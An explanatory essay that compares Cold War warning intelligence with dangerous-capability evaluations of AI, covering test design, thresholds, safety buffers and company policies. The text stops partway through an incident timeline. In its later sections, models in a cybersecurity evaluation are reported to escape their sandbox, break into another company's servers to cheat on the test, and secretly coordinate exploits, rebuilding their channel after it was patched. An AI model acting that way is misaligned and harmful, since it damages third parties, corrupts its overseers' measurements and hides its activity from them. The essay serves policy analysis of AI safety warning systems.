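# Dangerous-Capability Evaluations as a Warning System for AI

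## Intelligence warning and AI capability tests

Dangerous-capability evaluations are tests of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone develop a biological weapon. AI companies run them on new models, usually before release, and so do government institutes and independent research groups. The results inform decisions about how tightly to secure a model, who may use it, and whether to release it.

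Capability tests used as a warning system should reveal a danger while there is still time to prepare for it. Governments have long experience with such systems, much of it from the Cold War, when the United States set up a permanent organisation to watch for signs of surprise attack. Analysts who worked on the problem wrote about why warnings come late, why people misread them and why a correct warning sometimes changes nothing. Much, but not all, of their work applies to AI.

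### How warning intelligence works

Warning intelligence is the part of intelligence work that tries to anticipate hostile action, above all military attack. Cynthia Grabo, who spent three decades as a warning analyst for the US government, traces it to the first years of the Cold War in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which she wrote in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. In the late 1940s, around the time of the Soviet blockade of Berlin, analysts began drawing up informal lists of things a country would do before going to war. North Korea's attack on South Korea in June 1950 then caught the intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Within weeks, an interagency group soon named the Watch Committee was meeting weekly to review the evidence. The committee lasted 25 years, and the agencies also set up alert centres with officers on duty around the clock, according to Grabo's shorter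 1987 guide, *Warning Intelligence*.

Intelligence warning involves choosing indicators, collecting information, judging it, communicating the judgement and deciding what to do. China's entry into the Korean War in the autumn of 1950 illustrates each of these steps, one of which failed. By October, American and allied troops under General Douglas MacArthur were pushing north through Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and the US government needed to know whether China would fight.

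An indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, whose appearance suggests that a feared development is more likely. Grabo distinguishes it from an indication, which is information that the sign has appeared. "Calls up reservists" is an indicator, and a report that reservists are arriving at their barracks is an indication. Analysts draw up military indicators by working out what an army must do before it can fight. They look at whether the country has mobilised, whether units have left their home stations for assembly areas, whether the army has requisitioned transport, and how long its forces would need to reach full readiness. Political indicators are harder to draw up because a government has to do very little politically before it attacks. Germany signed its non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union about a week before the Second World War began, and almost everyone understood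 what it meant. But Japan, which needed surprise at Pearl Harbor, avoided any political move that might have pointed to Hawaii.

In the Chinese case, collection went fairly well. On 3 October 1950 Chinese officials summoned the Indian ambassador in Beijing and told him that China would enter the war if US and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line between North and South Korea. There were also reports of a troop build-up in Manchuria, next to the Korean border. Around 26 October allied forces detected Chinese troops inside Korea, and later took prisoners and identified units. In early November Chinese propaganda shifted to all-out support for the North. Collectors do not always have this much to work with, and what they find depends on where they are told to look. Grabo argues that the United States could have avoided the Pearl Harbor disaster if it had used all its available reconnaissance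 to search for the Japanese task force. Officials did not order that search because they did not take the threat seriously enough.

Analysts were slow to accept the build-up and underestimated the total Chinese strength. When MacArthur met President Truman on Wake Island on 15 October, both men brought assessments that Chinese intervention was unlikely. On 15 November, the interagency committee reached a judgement that Grabo regards as a substantial warning of major intervention, though one that could have been clearer and more forceful.

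At this step, analysts estimate a probability. Grabo distrusts consensus estimates because adding more people tends to dilute the judgement, and in past crises a minority within each agency often held the most accurate view. She also thinks a warning doesn't need a high probability. Warning of even a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would, in her view, probably have led the navy to disperse the fleet. But analysts who always report the worst case soon lose their audience. Assumptions can do as much damage as missing facts. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Jack Davis, 2002) describes how US analysts repeatedly judged Iraq unlikely to start a war in the year before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. They believed Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, and so many of them shared this belief that they rarely examined it.

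The analyst then has to convey the judgement to policymakers. Grabo's best-known principle is that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. A sentence on the fourth page of a long report does not meet this standard. Neither does a statement that the enemy could attack if he chose to, which a busy reader may take as reassurance that he has not yet chosen to. Grabo advises analysts to repeat their warnings, since a qualified warning last week does not excuse silence this week. The National Intelligence University (2024) takes a similar view in a monograph on the theory of warning, writing that intelligence services communicate threats to prompt and enable an informed response.

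By the time China launched its main offensive in Korea on 26 November, no commander had halted the advance to the Yalu or prepared defences against a large Chinese attack. Grabo argues that there was plenty of intelligence but it was useless because nobody acted on it, although historians remember the episode as an intelligence failure. She writes that a single staff officer could have changed the course of events by convincing MacArthur. She grants that policymakers have reasons to hesitate, since mobilisation is expensive, alarms the public and may provoke the attack it was meant to deter. There are several competing theories of why leaders discount sound warnings.

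### Strategic warning, tactical warning and noise

Jack Davis (2003), who had been associated with the CIA since 1956, distinguishes tactical from strategic warning by how specific the warning is. Tactical warning is notice of a specific, imminent event, including when, where or how it will happen. Analysts produce it by looking for diagnostic detail about the perpetrator, the target and the timing. Strategic warning is notice that the level or character of a threat is changing, given early enough for the recipient to alter policy or preparedness. It rests on inference and describes the danger only in general terms.

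Grabo instead distinguishes tactical from strategic warning by time. She defines tactical warning as warning that an attack is under way or that forces are already in motion, and strategic warning as any warning issued early enough for leaders to take countermeasures. Her scheme and Davis's usually agree, but Davis's is more useful for AI, where nobody may ever observe forces in motion.

Davis illustrates the two kinds of warning with a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come. The homeowner can still light the garden, fit better locks and install an alarm, and he can do more if the neighbourhood becomes a more attractive target. Knowing that burglaries are rising is strategic warning, which is useful even if tactical warning, of the particular night, never arrives. Davis holds that intelligence services can reduce tactical surprise but never eliminate it, and some writers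 extend this claim to warning as a whole. Davis counts the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a tactical surprise, although US officials had received, and believed, a general warning that a major al-Qaeda attack was increasingly likely.

The absence of surprise is therefore a poor measure of success. Davis cites a 1996 working group on intelligence reform, which proposed asking whether the country was at an appropriate level of readiness. By that measure, a state that is caught off guard by a particular attack but well prepared for attacks of that type has done better than one that foresaw the attack but could not defend against it. Strategic surprise, in this sense, is an important development for which decision-makers are unprepared, whether or not there were signs of it.

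Strategic warning involves a trade-off between timeliness and credibility. An analyst who waits for hard evidence will probably warn too late for anyone to prepare, but one who warns early, on inference alone, may fail to persuade officials to spend money on a danger they cannot see.

The evidence itself is the other source of trouble. In her study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the US research organisation RAND Corporation, distinguished signals from noise. Signals are information that points to the coming event, and noise is everything else that arrives at the same time, including reports that are wrong or point in another direction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*, the signals before Pearl Harbor included decoded Japanese cables and ship movements, which reached officials amid a mass of conflicting material.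 The publisher's description of the book, Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, adds that the signals were scattered across several government agencies. Some were lost among signs of a Japanese move south or into Siberia, while bureaucracy slowed others and secrecy rules kept others from circulating. The signals are easier to pick out afterwards, because by then everyone knows which ones mattered.

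### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation differs from other tests of an AI model's abilities because it is linked to a particular harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The guide pictures the path as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a specified actor can bring about a specified harmful outcome. The rungs are the things the actor needs, such as money, expertise, materials and access. A state or a criminal gang already has some of these, while a novice has few. The evaluator's job is to find out which missing rungs the model supplies, compared with the tools the actor could already use.

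The same model can be dangerous in one person's hands and nearly useless in another's. A model that explains uranium enrichment, for example, is little help to someone who has no centrifuges. In one biology study that CSIS describes, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial put 153 participants in a real laboratory with models from mid-2025 and found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multistage procedure. A good score on a test of written instructions therefore does not establish that a model helps people complete the laboratory work.

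Computer security is easier to test because it all happens on computers. The simplest format is a capture-the-flag exercise, which security professionals also use to train people. The tester sets up a small isolated network, known as a sandbox, containing a server with a deliberate weakness, such as a login form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. The tester then hides the flag, a string of random characters, in a file on that server that only an intruder could read. The model gets a written goal, a command line on another machine in the sandbox, and a limit on time or computation.

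From there the model repeatedly issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next one. It may begin by listing the services the server offers, notice the login form, try a few inputs and see from an error message that the database is exposed. If it can use that weakness to get a password, it logs in, searches the files and submits the string it finds. A short program checks whether the string matches the flag, so scoring doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

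One success could be luck, so testers repeat the exercise and record how often the model captures the flag, for example in seven runs out of ten. They then move to harder servers, and to chains of servers where breaking into one gives access to the next. Many testers also record how long each task takes a human expert. They use these times to calculate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber task such models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

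The score also depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, further training or more computation. A model that fails with only a command line may succeed when given a vulnerability scanner and ten times as many attempts. A failed test therefore supports a weaker conclusion than a passed one, because it shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions.

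The companies that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this testing themselves. Government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also run tests, as do independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research. The developer largely decides how much access these outside testers get and how early they get it.

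A test score can serve as a warning only if someone has decided beforehand what it would mean. Capability thresholds do this by specifying the level of ability at which stronger safeguards or other action are due. For example, a developer might decide that if a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, only vetted security teams will have access to it. Several companies publish policies based on such thresholds. Anthropic calls its tiers of protection AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 it announced that it was activating the third. Some proposals set the threshold below the level considered dangerous, to leave a safety buffer, and some tie it to a response agreed beforehand, which makes it a tripwire.

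The gate in the CSIS guide is the point where a given group could actually carry out a given attack, while a threshold is a company's decision about when to act. Ideally the company acts before anyone reaches the gate, but nobody can directly measure the distance between the two, and a model could become dangerous long before it crosses a badly placed threshold.

### How far the comparison holds

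*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the intelligence method to the danger that people lose control of an AI system. It keeps the distinction between indicators and indications, and lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without authorisation. Its warning scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, at which control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. At Level 1 the signs appear only in research settings, and at Level 2 isolated incidents occur in real use.

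The scale from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues tracks how AI systems have behaved, while capability thresholds concern what a model could do if someone asked. Measurable harm is one of the signs of Level 4 on their scale, so some of the damage may already have happened by the time that level is reached. A capability test can in principle give warning before anyone has misused the model.

In Davis's terms, a capability result is strategic warning. If a model can break into company networks, the level of threat has changed, but the test doesn't indicate who will attack which company, or when. Tactical warning would have to come from another source, such as the developer's own monitoring, which might detect a customer using the model to attack a hospital. The table compares the parts of the two systems.

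| Element | Cold War military warning | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A step an army takes before attacking, such as moving units to assembly areas | Success on a task, or a set of tasks, that lies on a path to harm |
| Collection schedule | Continuous, with a weekly committee review and extra effort in a crisis | At chosen points, mostly before release, sometimes during training or after an upgrade |
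| Alert level | A judgement of how probable an attack is, usually in words | A capability threshold, reached or not reached |
| Analyst | Government specialists with no part in the forces they watch | Mostly the developer's own staff, with some government and independent testers |
| Recipient | Military commanders and political leaders | The developer's leadership first, then governments, customers and the public |
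| Response | Combat alerts, troop movements, diplomacy | Tighter security, restricted access, delayed release, time for defenders to fix weaknesses |

The comparison is weaker in the first row of the table, because an evaluator can run the model and watch what happens. Cold War analysts had no such test, and Grabo called warning a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late. MacArthur might have listened in 1950 if analysts had been able to rehearse the Chinese offensive a hundred times. Anybody with access to a model can check in an afternoon whether it can break into a certain kind of server, and a sceptic can repeat the test with other prompts.

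This advantage comes with drawbacks. A moving army leaves traces even if no one has planned to look for them, while a model's abilities can go unnoticed until someone runs the right test. A direct test also detects a capability only once the model has it. That leaves only the time before release or misuse to prepare, unless testers have also been watching for precursor capabilities, lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one.

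The analysts of 1950 had to weigh China's intentions as well as its forces to predict what Beijing would decide. A developer testing its own model usually faces no hostile planner who has picked a date or arranged a feint. This removes one cause of false alarms, which is that a planner can change the date. In the winter of 1939–40 Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, and by May the French and Dutch had heard so many warnings that they failed to alert their forces for the real attack. But having a planner to study also helps analysts, because armies need fuel and ammunition before they can advance, and an analyst who knows the enemy's doctrine knows roughly what to expect first. AI development follows no such doctrine, so evaluators have to choose precursor capabilities using a theory about which abilities develop first. Testing a model also gives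 no information about the intentions of people who might misuse it.

Models can spoil their own tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their sandbox and reached the internet. According to CSIS, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Such cheating corrupts the measurement even without a plot against OpenAI, because the checking program scores a stolen answer the same as one the model worked out itself. The break-in was still stronger evidence of cyber capability than a good score would have been.

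The largest difference is who assesses the danger. The Watch Committee had no stake in the Chinese army. An AI developer builds the system, chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it stands to lose money if the answer is yes. In one respect this shortens the chain that failed in Korea, because the people who find the danger work for the people who can restrict the model. But it also makes the warning depend heavily on one organisation's judgement. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI's models in training had been using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI discovered this after the activity caused an outage, patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days, the models had recreated the channel they used to coordinate.

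Others who would need to prepare, such as hospitals, software maintainers and governments, are outside the company, so by Grabo's principle they have no warning until the company tells them. CSIS recommends that Congress fund access for independent evaluators and that government agencies require recurring tests and incident reports for the advanced systems they buy. These measures would put some of the analysts, and some of the recipients of warnings, outside the company that makes the system.

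## The view that capability tests can give timely warning

Many researchers who design capability tests think the tests can reveal a danger early enough for developers and governments to prepare. They reason that an AI model rarely gains a dangerous ability without first gaining lesser ones that testers can measure. They also think developers will respond faster when those lesser abilities appear if they have agreed on their response in advance.

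To break into a well-defended company network without help, a model would have to find a weakness, turn it into a working attack, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and keep to a plan for many hours. A model that fails at any of these cannot carry out the whole attack, and testers can check each of them separately. Progress on the individual skills therefore gives some warning before a model can carry out the whole attack.

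People who hold this view also expect abilities to grow fairly steadily. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's version of this assumption, which they call approximate continuity. They expect no large jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computation and research effort grow gradually. The assumption ties progress to these inputs rather than to time, so if AI systems sped up AI research, a year's progress might take a few months without the steps getting any larger. Tests timed by growth in the inputs would still catch those steps, but tests run at fixed intervals of months might miss them.

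The argument for agreeing on a response beforehand starts from Grabo's point that leaders have reasons to hesitate when a warning arrives. Restricting a popular model costs money, and somebody can always ask for one more test. A company that chose its response a year earlier has less to argue about, and its engineers may already have built the safeguards. Until the warning arrives, the company also avoids paying for strict protection against abilities that no model has yet.

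### From early warning to tripwires

Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups set out an influential early version of this view in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). Google DeepMind publicly presented the proposal as an early warning system. Shevlane and his colleagues wanted developers to test both what a model can do and whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. The abilities to test for included cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, acquiring weapons and developing AI. Testing would start before a large training run, on smaller or earlier models, and continue during training and after release. A worrying result on a small model could lead the developer to delay the larger one or change the training method.

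If-then commitments attach a fixed response to each evaluation result, which Shevlane and colleagues did not do. Several companies began publishing policies built on such commitments in late 2023. Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if necessary.

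Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire, a term he reserves for abilities that might emerge fairly soon and could do enormous damage. As a guide, he looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of costing society more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real likelihood of costing more than $100 billion. The safeguards against the threat must also be hard to build. If a quick, cheap fix would remove the risk, the developer should apply it as soon as the risk looks plausible.

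Karnofsky's first tripwire concerns basic chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can advise a non-expert as well as a human expert could, so that an attempt to make and release a potentially catastrophic weapon would have a substantial chance of success. The non-expert he has in mind has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still also want to. A model at this level would give every user an expert adviser. Judging by the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic, Karnofsky thinks the damage could run to trillions of dollars.

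To block this route to harm, the developer must ensure that users cannot reliably get such advice out of the model. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy without the developer's safeguards. Neither problem had been solved in 2024, when users could still talk commercial models into breaking their rules, a practice known as jailbreaking. Karnofsky thinks both safeguards may need breakthroughs, so developers should start work on them long before a model reaches the tripwire. If the model reaches it before the safeguards are ready, the developer holds the model back.

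The ideal test would give determined amateurs the model and some basic equipment, ask them to produce a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run this test safely. Karnofsky proposes the hardest safe substitute, which he calls a limit evaluation. Participants might attempt the most difficult parts of the process in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between people. CSIS describes a laboratory trial of roughly this type with 153 participants.

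Limit evaluations are slow and expensive, so testers would mostly rely on cheaper tests of abilities that a model would need in order to pass one. For example, a model that can't answer questions about laboratory technique is very unlikely to be able to guide an amateur through laboratory work. These tests give good reassurance while models fail them, but once models start passing, the results are little help in judging how close the danger is. A model that passes the limit evaluation might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but testers would have no practical way to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act on that assumption.

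His other tripwires cover help for state weapons programmes, two kinds of cyber capability, persuasion, and the automation of AI research. He calls the whole list a sketch. He argues that companies were building ever larger models without waiting for a full analysis of the risks, so they shouldn't wait for one before committing to safeguards.

### The safety buffer

A tripwire set exactly at the dangerous level of capability would give no advance warning. Testers examine a model only periodically, so it could pass that level between tests. A safety buffer addresses this by setting the tripwire at a lower level.

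In Google DeepMind's method, Shah and colleagues first define thresholds at which misuse could occur, then match each one to a score on a set of tests. The developer picks a lower score as the alert level and decides how often to test. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It can improve the model a good deal with little extra computation, so the testing schedule also needs a time limit.

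The buffer has to be larger than the progress a model can make between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, combined a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute with a sixfold buffer. Suppose a dangerous ability would appear at 60 units of effective compute, which puts the alert level at 10. A model tested just below 10 units raises no alarm. The next test, due by the time the model reaches 40 units, does raise one. The developer can then increase effective compute by half before the model reaches 60.

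The safeguards must be ready within that remaining margin. Shah and colleagues would have the developer forecast when a model will reach the threshold and time the work accordingly. Unlike a Cold War analyst, a developer can also stop the advance. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the British research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next level. Such a commitment makes a narrow buffer tolerable because progress stops when the safeguards are late, whereas without one safety depends on the forecast being right.

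Capability tests worked roughly as intended for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2025 the model passed the alert level for helping with cyberattacks but did not reach the dangerous level. The company judged that a later version might reach it within months, and sped up its work on safeguards. The case shows that an alert can come before a model reaches the dangerous level, but not how far in advance.

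Nobody has a reliable way to set the width of the buffer. On the web page where it tracks changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on past observations and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024.

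### Company frameworks since 2023

The table compares the threshold policies of Anthropic (version 3.4), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025). Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert levels | Thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in several areas, with lower alert levels |
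| Test frequency | No fixed test interval, but a risk report every three to six months and extra reports on some much more capable models | When a new or updated release could plausibly reach a threshold not already covered | Regularly, without a fixed interval |
| Required action | The company's own plan for each threshold, with a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | Adequate safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | An assessment of how close the model is to the dangerous level, followed by a response plan |

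Anthropic has rewritten its policy most thoroughly. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all those with such models can contain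 the risk.

The testing schedule has loosened too. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests for improvements made after initial training from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and its most recent round had still finished three days late. The current policy sets a timetable for reports but lets the company decide when to test.

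Other changes have made the policy stricter, mostly by letting more people check the company's reasoning. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted risk reports. A trust that helps govern the company can demand an outside review, and the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Once a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, outside review is required for any report with significant redactions.

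That threshold also shows how an alert level can refer to the future. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or about an 81-fold gain. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026 because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

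The company announced the change before it thought any released model had brought it about, as an early warning system should, but the alert may still have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the announcement, judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

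OpenAI (2023) introduced its first framework as a living document. It called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and it covered persuasion as well as weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion because, OpenAI argued, it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

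*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is a critical essay, but it calls the new structure more sensible and praises the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. Its main criticism is that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works, which makes the framework a weak commitment.

OpenAI applied this framework to its Astra model in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 18 August, it was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, it confirmed that the model was Critical (OpenAI,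 *Path to Astra*). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Supporters of capability tests can fairly count this as a success, because OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason to act, told the public within a day, and announced stronger safeguards before it had finished its assessment. It is a less impressive example of early warning, because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July. The company had therefore learned of the danger from real damage more than two weeks before its announcement about Astra. The alert also concerned the framework's top level, which left little room for a buffer above it.

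Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold and three-month figures in 2025 and now promises regular testing. It has also described some of its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, and these are of limited use if only one company adopts them. In September 2025 it tightened its framework by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of advanced models.

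All three companies originally set a fixed multiple of computation that would trigger a new test, and all have since removed it. They may well run better tests as a result, but nobody can work out from the current policies how far a model might advance between tests, as an outsider could from Anthropic's 2023 policy.

### Yellow lines, red lines and zones

With a single threshold, a developer must choose between doing nothing and doing something drastic. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, proposed a graded scheme in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). A red line marks an unacceptable level of risk, and a yellow line below it gives early warning. If a model is below the yellow line, in the green zone, the developer can release it and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, the developer strengthens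 its safeguards and limits who can use the model. Beyond the red line, it suspends development, release or both.

The yellow zone is a safety buffer with its own instructions. This helps with the trade-off between timeliness and credibility that Davis described, because a developer can respond to limited evidence with a modest step and save drastic action for later. When the Shanghai laboratory tested leading models in mid-2025, it placed all of them in the green or yellow zones.

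Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research are more concerned with who is told about an alert. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), they break each dangerous capability into precursor capabilities and group these into zones by how close they are to the red line. A developer that finds a precursor in its internal tests would report it to a government AI safety institute straight away, before releasing the model. As the precursors approach the red line, the institute would protect the information more tightly and might classify it. Institutes in different countries would also inform each other, since a capability developed in one country can endanger people in another.

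A software maintainer or a health ministry would then have some chance of learning about a capability through its government before the public gets access to it. The scheme depends on developers reporting promptly, even when doing so might delay their own product.

### Shared assumptions

All these designs assume that the chosen precursors appear before the dangerous abilities and that abilities grow in steps small enough for the tests to catch. Sceptics reply that a model may gain a dangerous ability without first passing the tests meant to precede it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

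Timely warning also depends on testers bringing out most of what a model can do. If weak elicitation lowers scores by more than the gap between the alert level and the dangerous level, a model could become dangerous before it triggers the alert. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, and has since required its testers to match the effort a likely attacker would make.

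Even a perfectly timed warning is useful only if developers can put adequate safeguards in place before the dangerous capability arrives. They can write down their response in advance, but they can't guarantee that the research it depends on will succeed in time. If nobody knows how to stop jailbreaks or keep a state from stealing the model's weights, the only agreed response left is to hold the model back.

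Holding back works fully only if competitors do the same, which is why Anthropic made its commitments conditional. To address this, its chief executive now proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and limit the speed of development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants companies to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. For supporters of capability tests, slower development would also make the existing buffers last longer.

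## The view that the signs are visible but nobody assembles them

A company's alert levels cover only its own models. Other evidence of danger appears in security logs, reports from victims of attacks and secret intelligence, and different organisations hold each kind. Some former US security officials consider this the main weakness of the warning system. They believe most of the signs are visible, but no institution is responsible for combining them and deciding what to do.

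AI companies know a great deal about what their models can do, but much less about who wants to misuse them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out in March that the companies lack classified threat intelligence, while the government lacks the technical expertise to understand how AI systems fail. Government testers could help combine the two kinds of knowledge, but they see only some of the models. Rosen and Covino write in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that existing government testing agreements appear to cover only models meant for public release. Companies typically use their most advanced models internally first, and never release some of them.

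Several US agencies divide the government's part of the work. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists, among others, the National Security Agency and a Treasury office that shares cyber threat information with the financial sector. Better coordination alone would not be enough, because nobody collects some of the signs. According to CNAS, the government had no systematic way in February 2026 to tell whether a cyberattack had relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods.

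### The comparison with 11 September 2001

Jen Easterly worked in counterterrorism and then led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025. In August 2026 she compared the state of AI with the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, in an article that the Oman Observer carried as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). In the summer of 2001, officials had intelligence placing two al-Qaeda members inside the United States. A memo from Phoenix had also raised concerns about how many people of interest were attending flight schools in Arizona, and classified reports kept arriving that suggested an attack was close. Easterly argues that they never assembled this information into a picture compelling enough to prompt action. She sees the same pattern before the Challenger explosion of 1986, when engineers had warned that cold weather could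 damage the space shuttle's seals.

*How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, supports part of this argument. The commission found that no single part of the intelligence community held all the relevant information. But it thought "connecting the dots" described the failure too narrowly. In each case it examined, nobody was firmly in charge and able to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks and track progress. If the commission was right, a body that just pools information would solve only part of the problem.

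According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, there was also no evidence that the agencies had regularly applied the warning methods developed since Pearl Harbor to al-Qaeda, except to al-Qaeda's work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They completed no national estimate of the terrorist threat between 1997 and the attacks. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, but the branch's chief started work only on 10 September, the day before the attacks.

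Much of the evidence about AI belongs to competing private companies, which makes it harder to assemble than the evidence in 2001. Most of that evidence belonged to agencies of a single government, and the president could order them to cooperate.

### The Hugging Face incident

Easterly's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI models broke in to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the company never intended to release, so a testing agreement limited to public releases would not have covered it.

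According to Easterly, the agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but reports no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

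The table shows who knew what, and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and one uses an improvised message board | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident | OpenAI's security team, whose leaders do not know about the message board |
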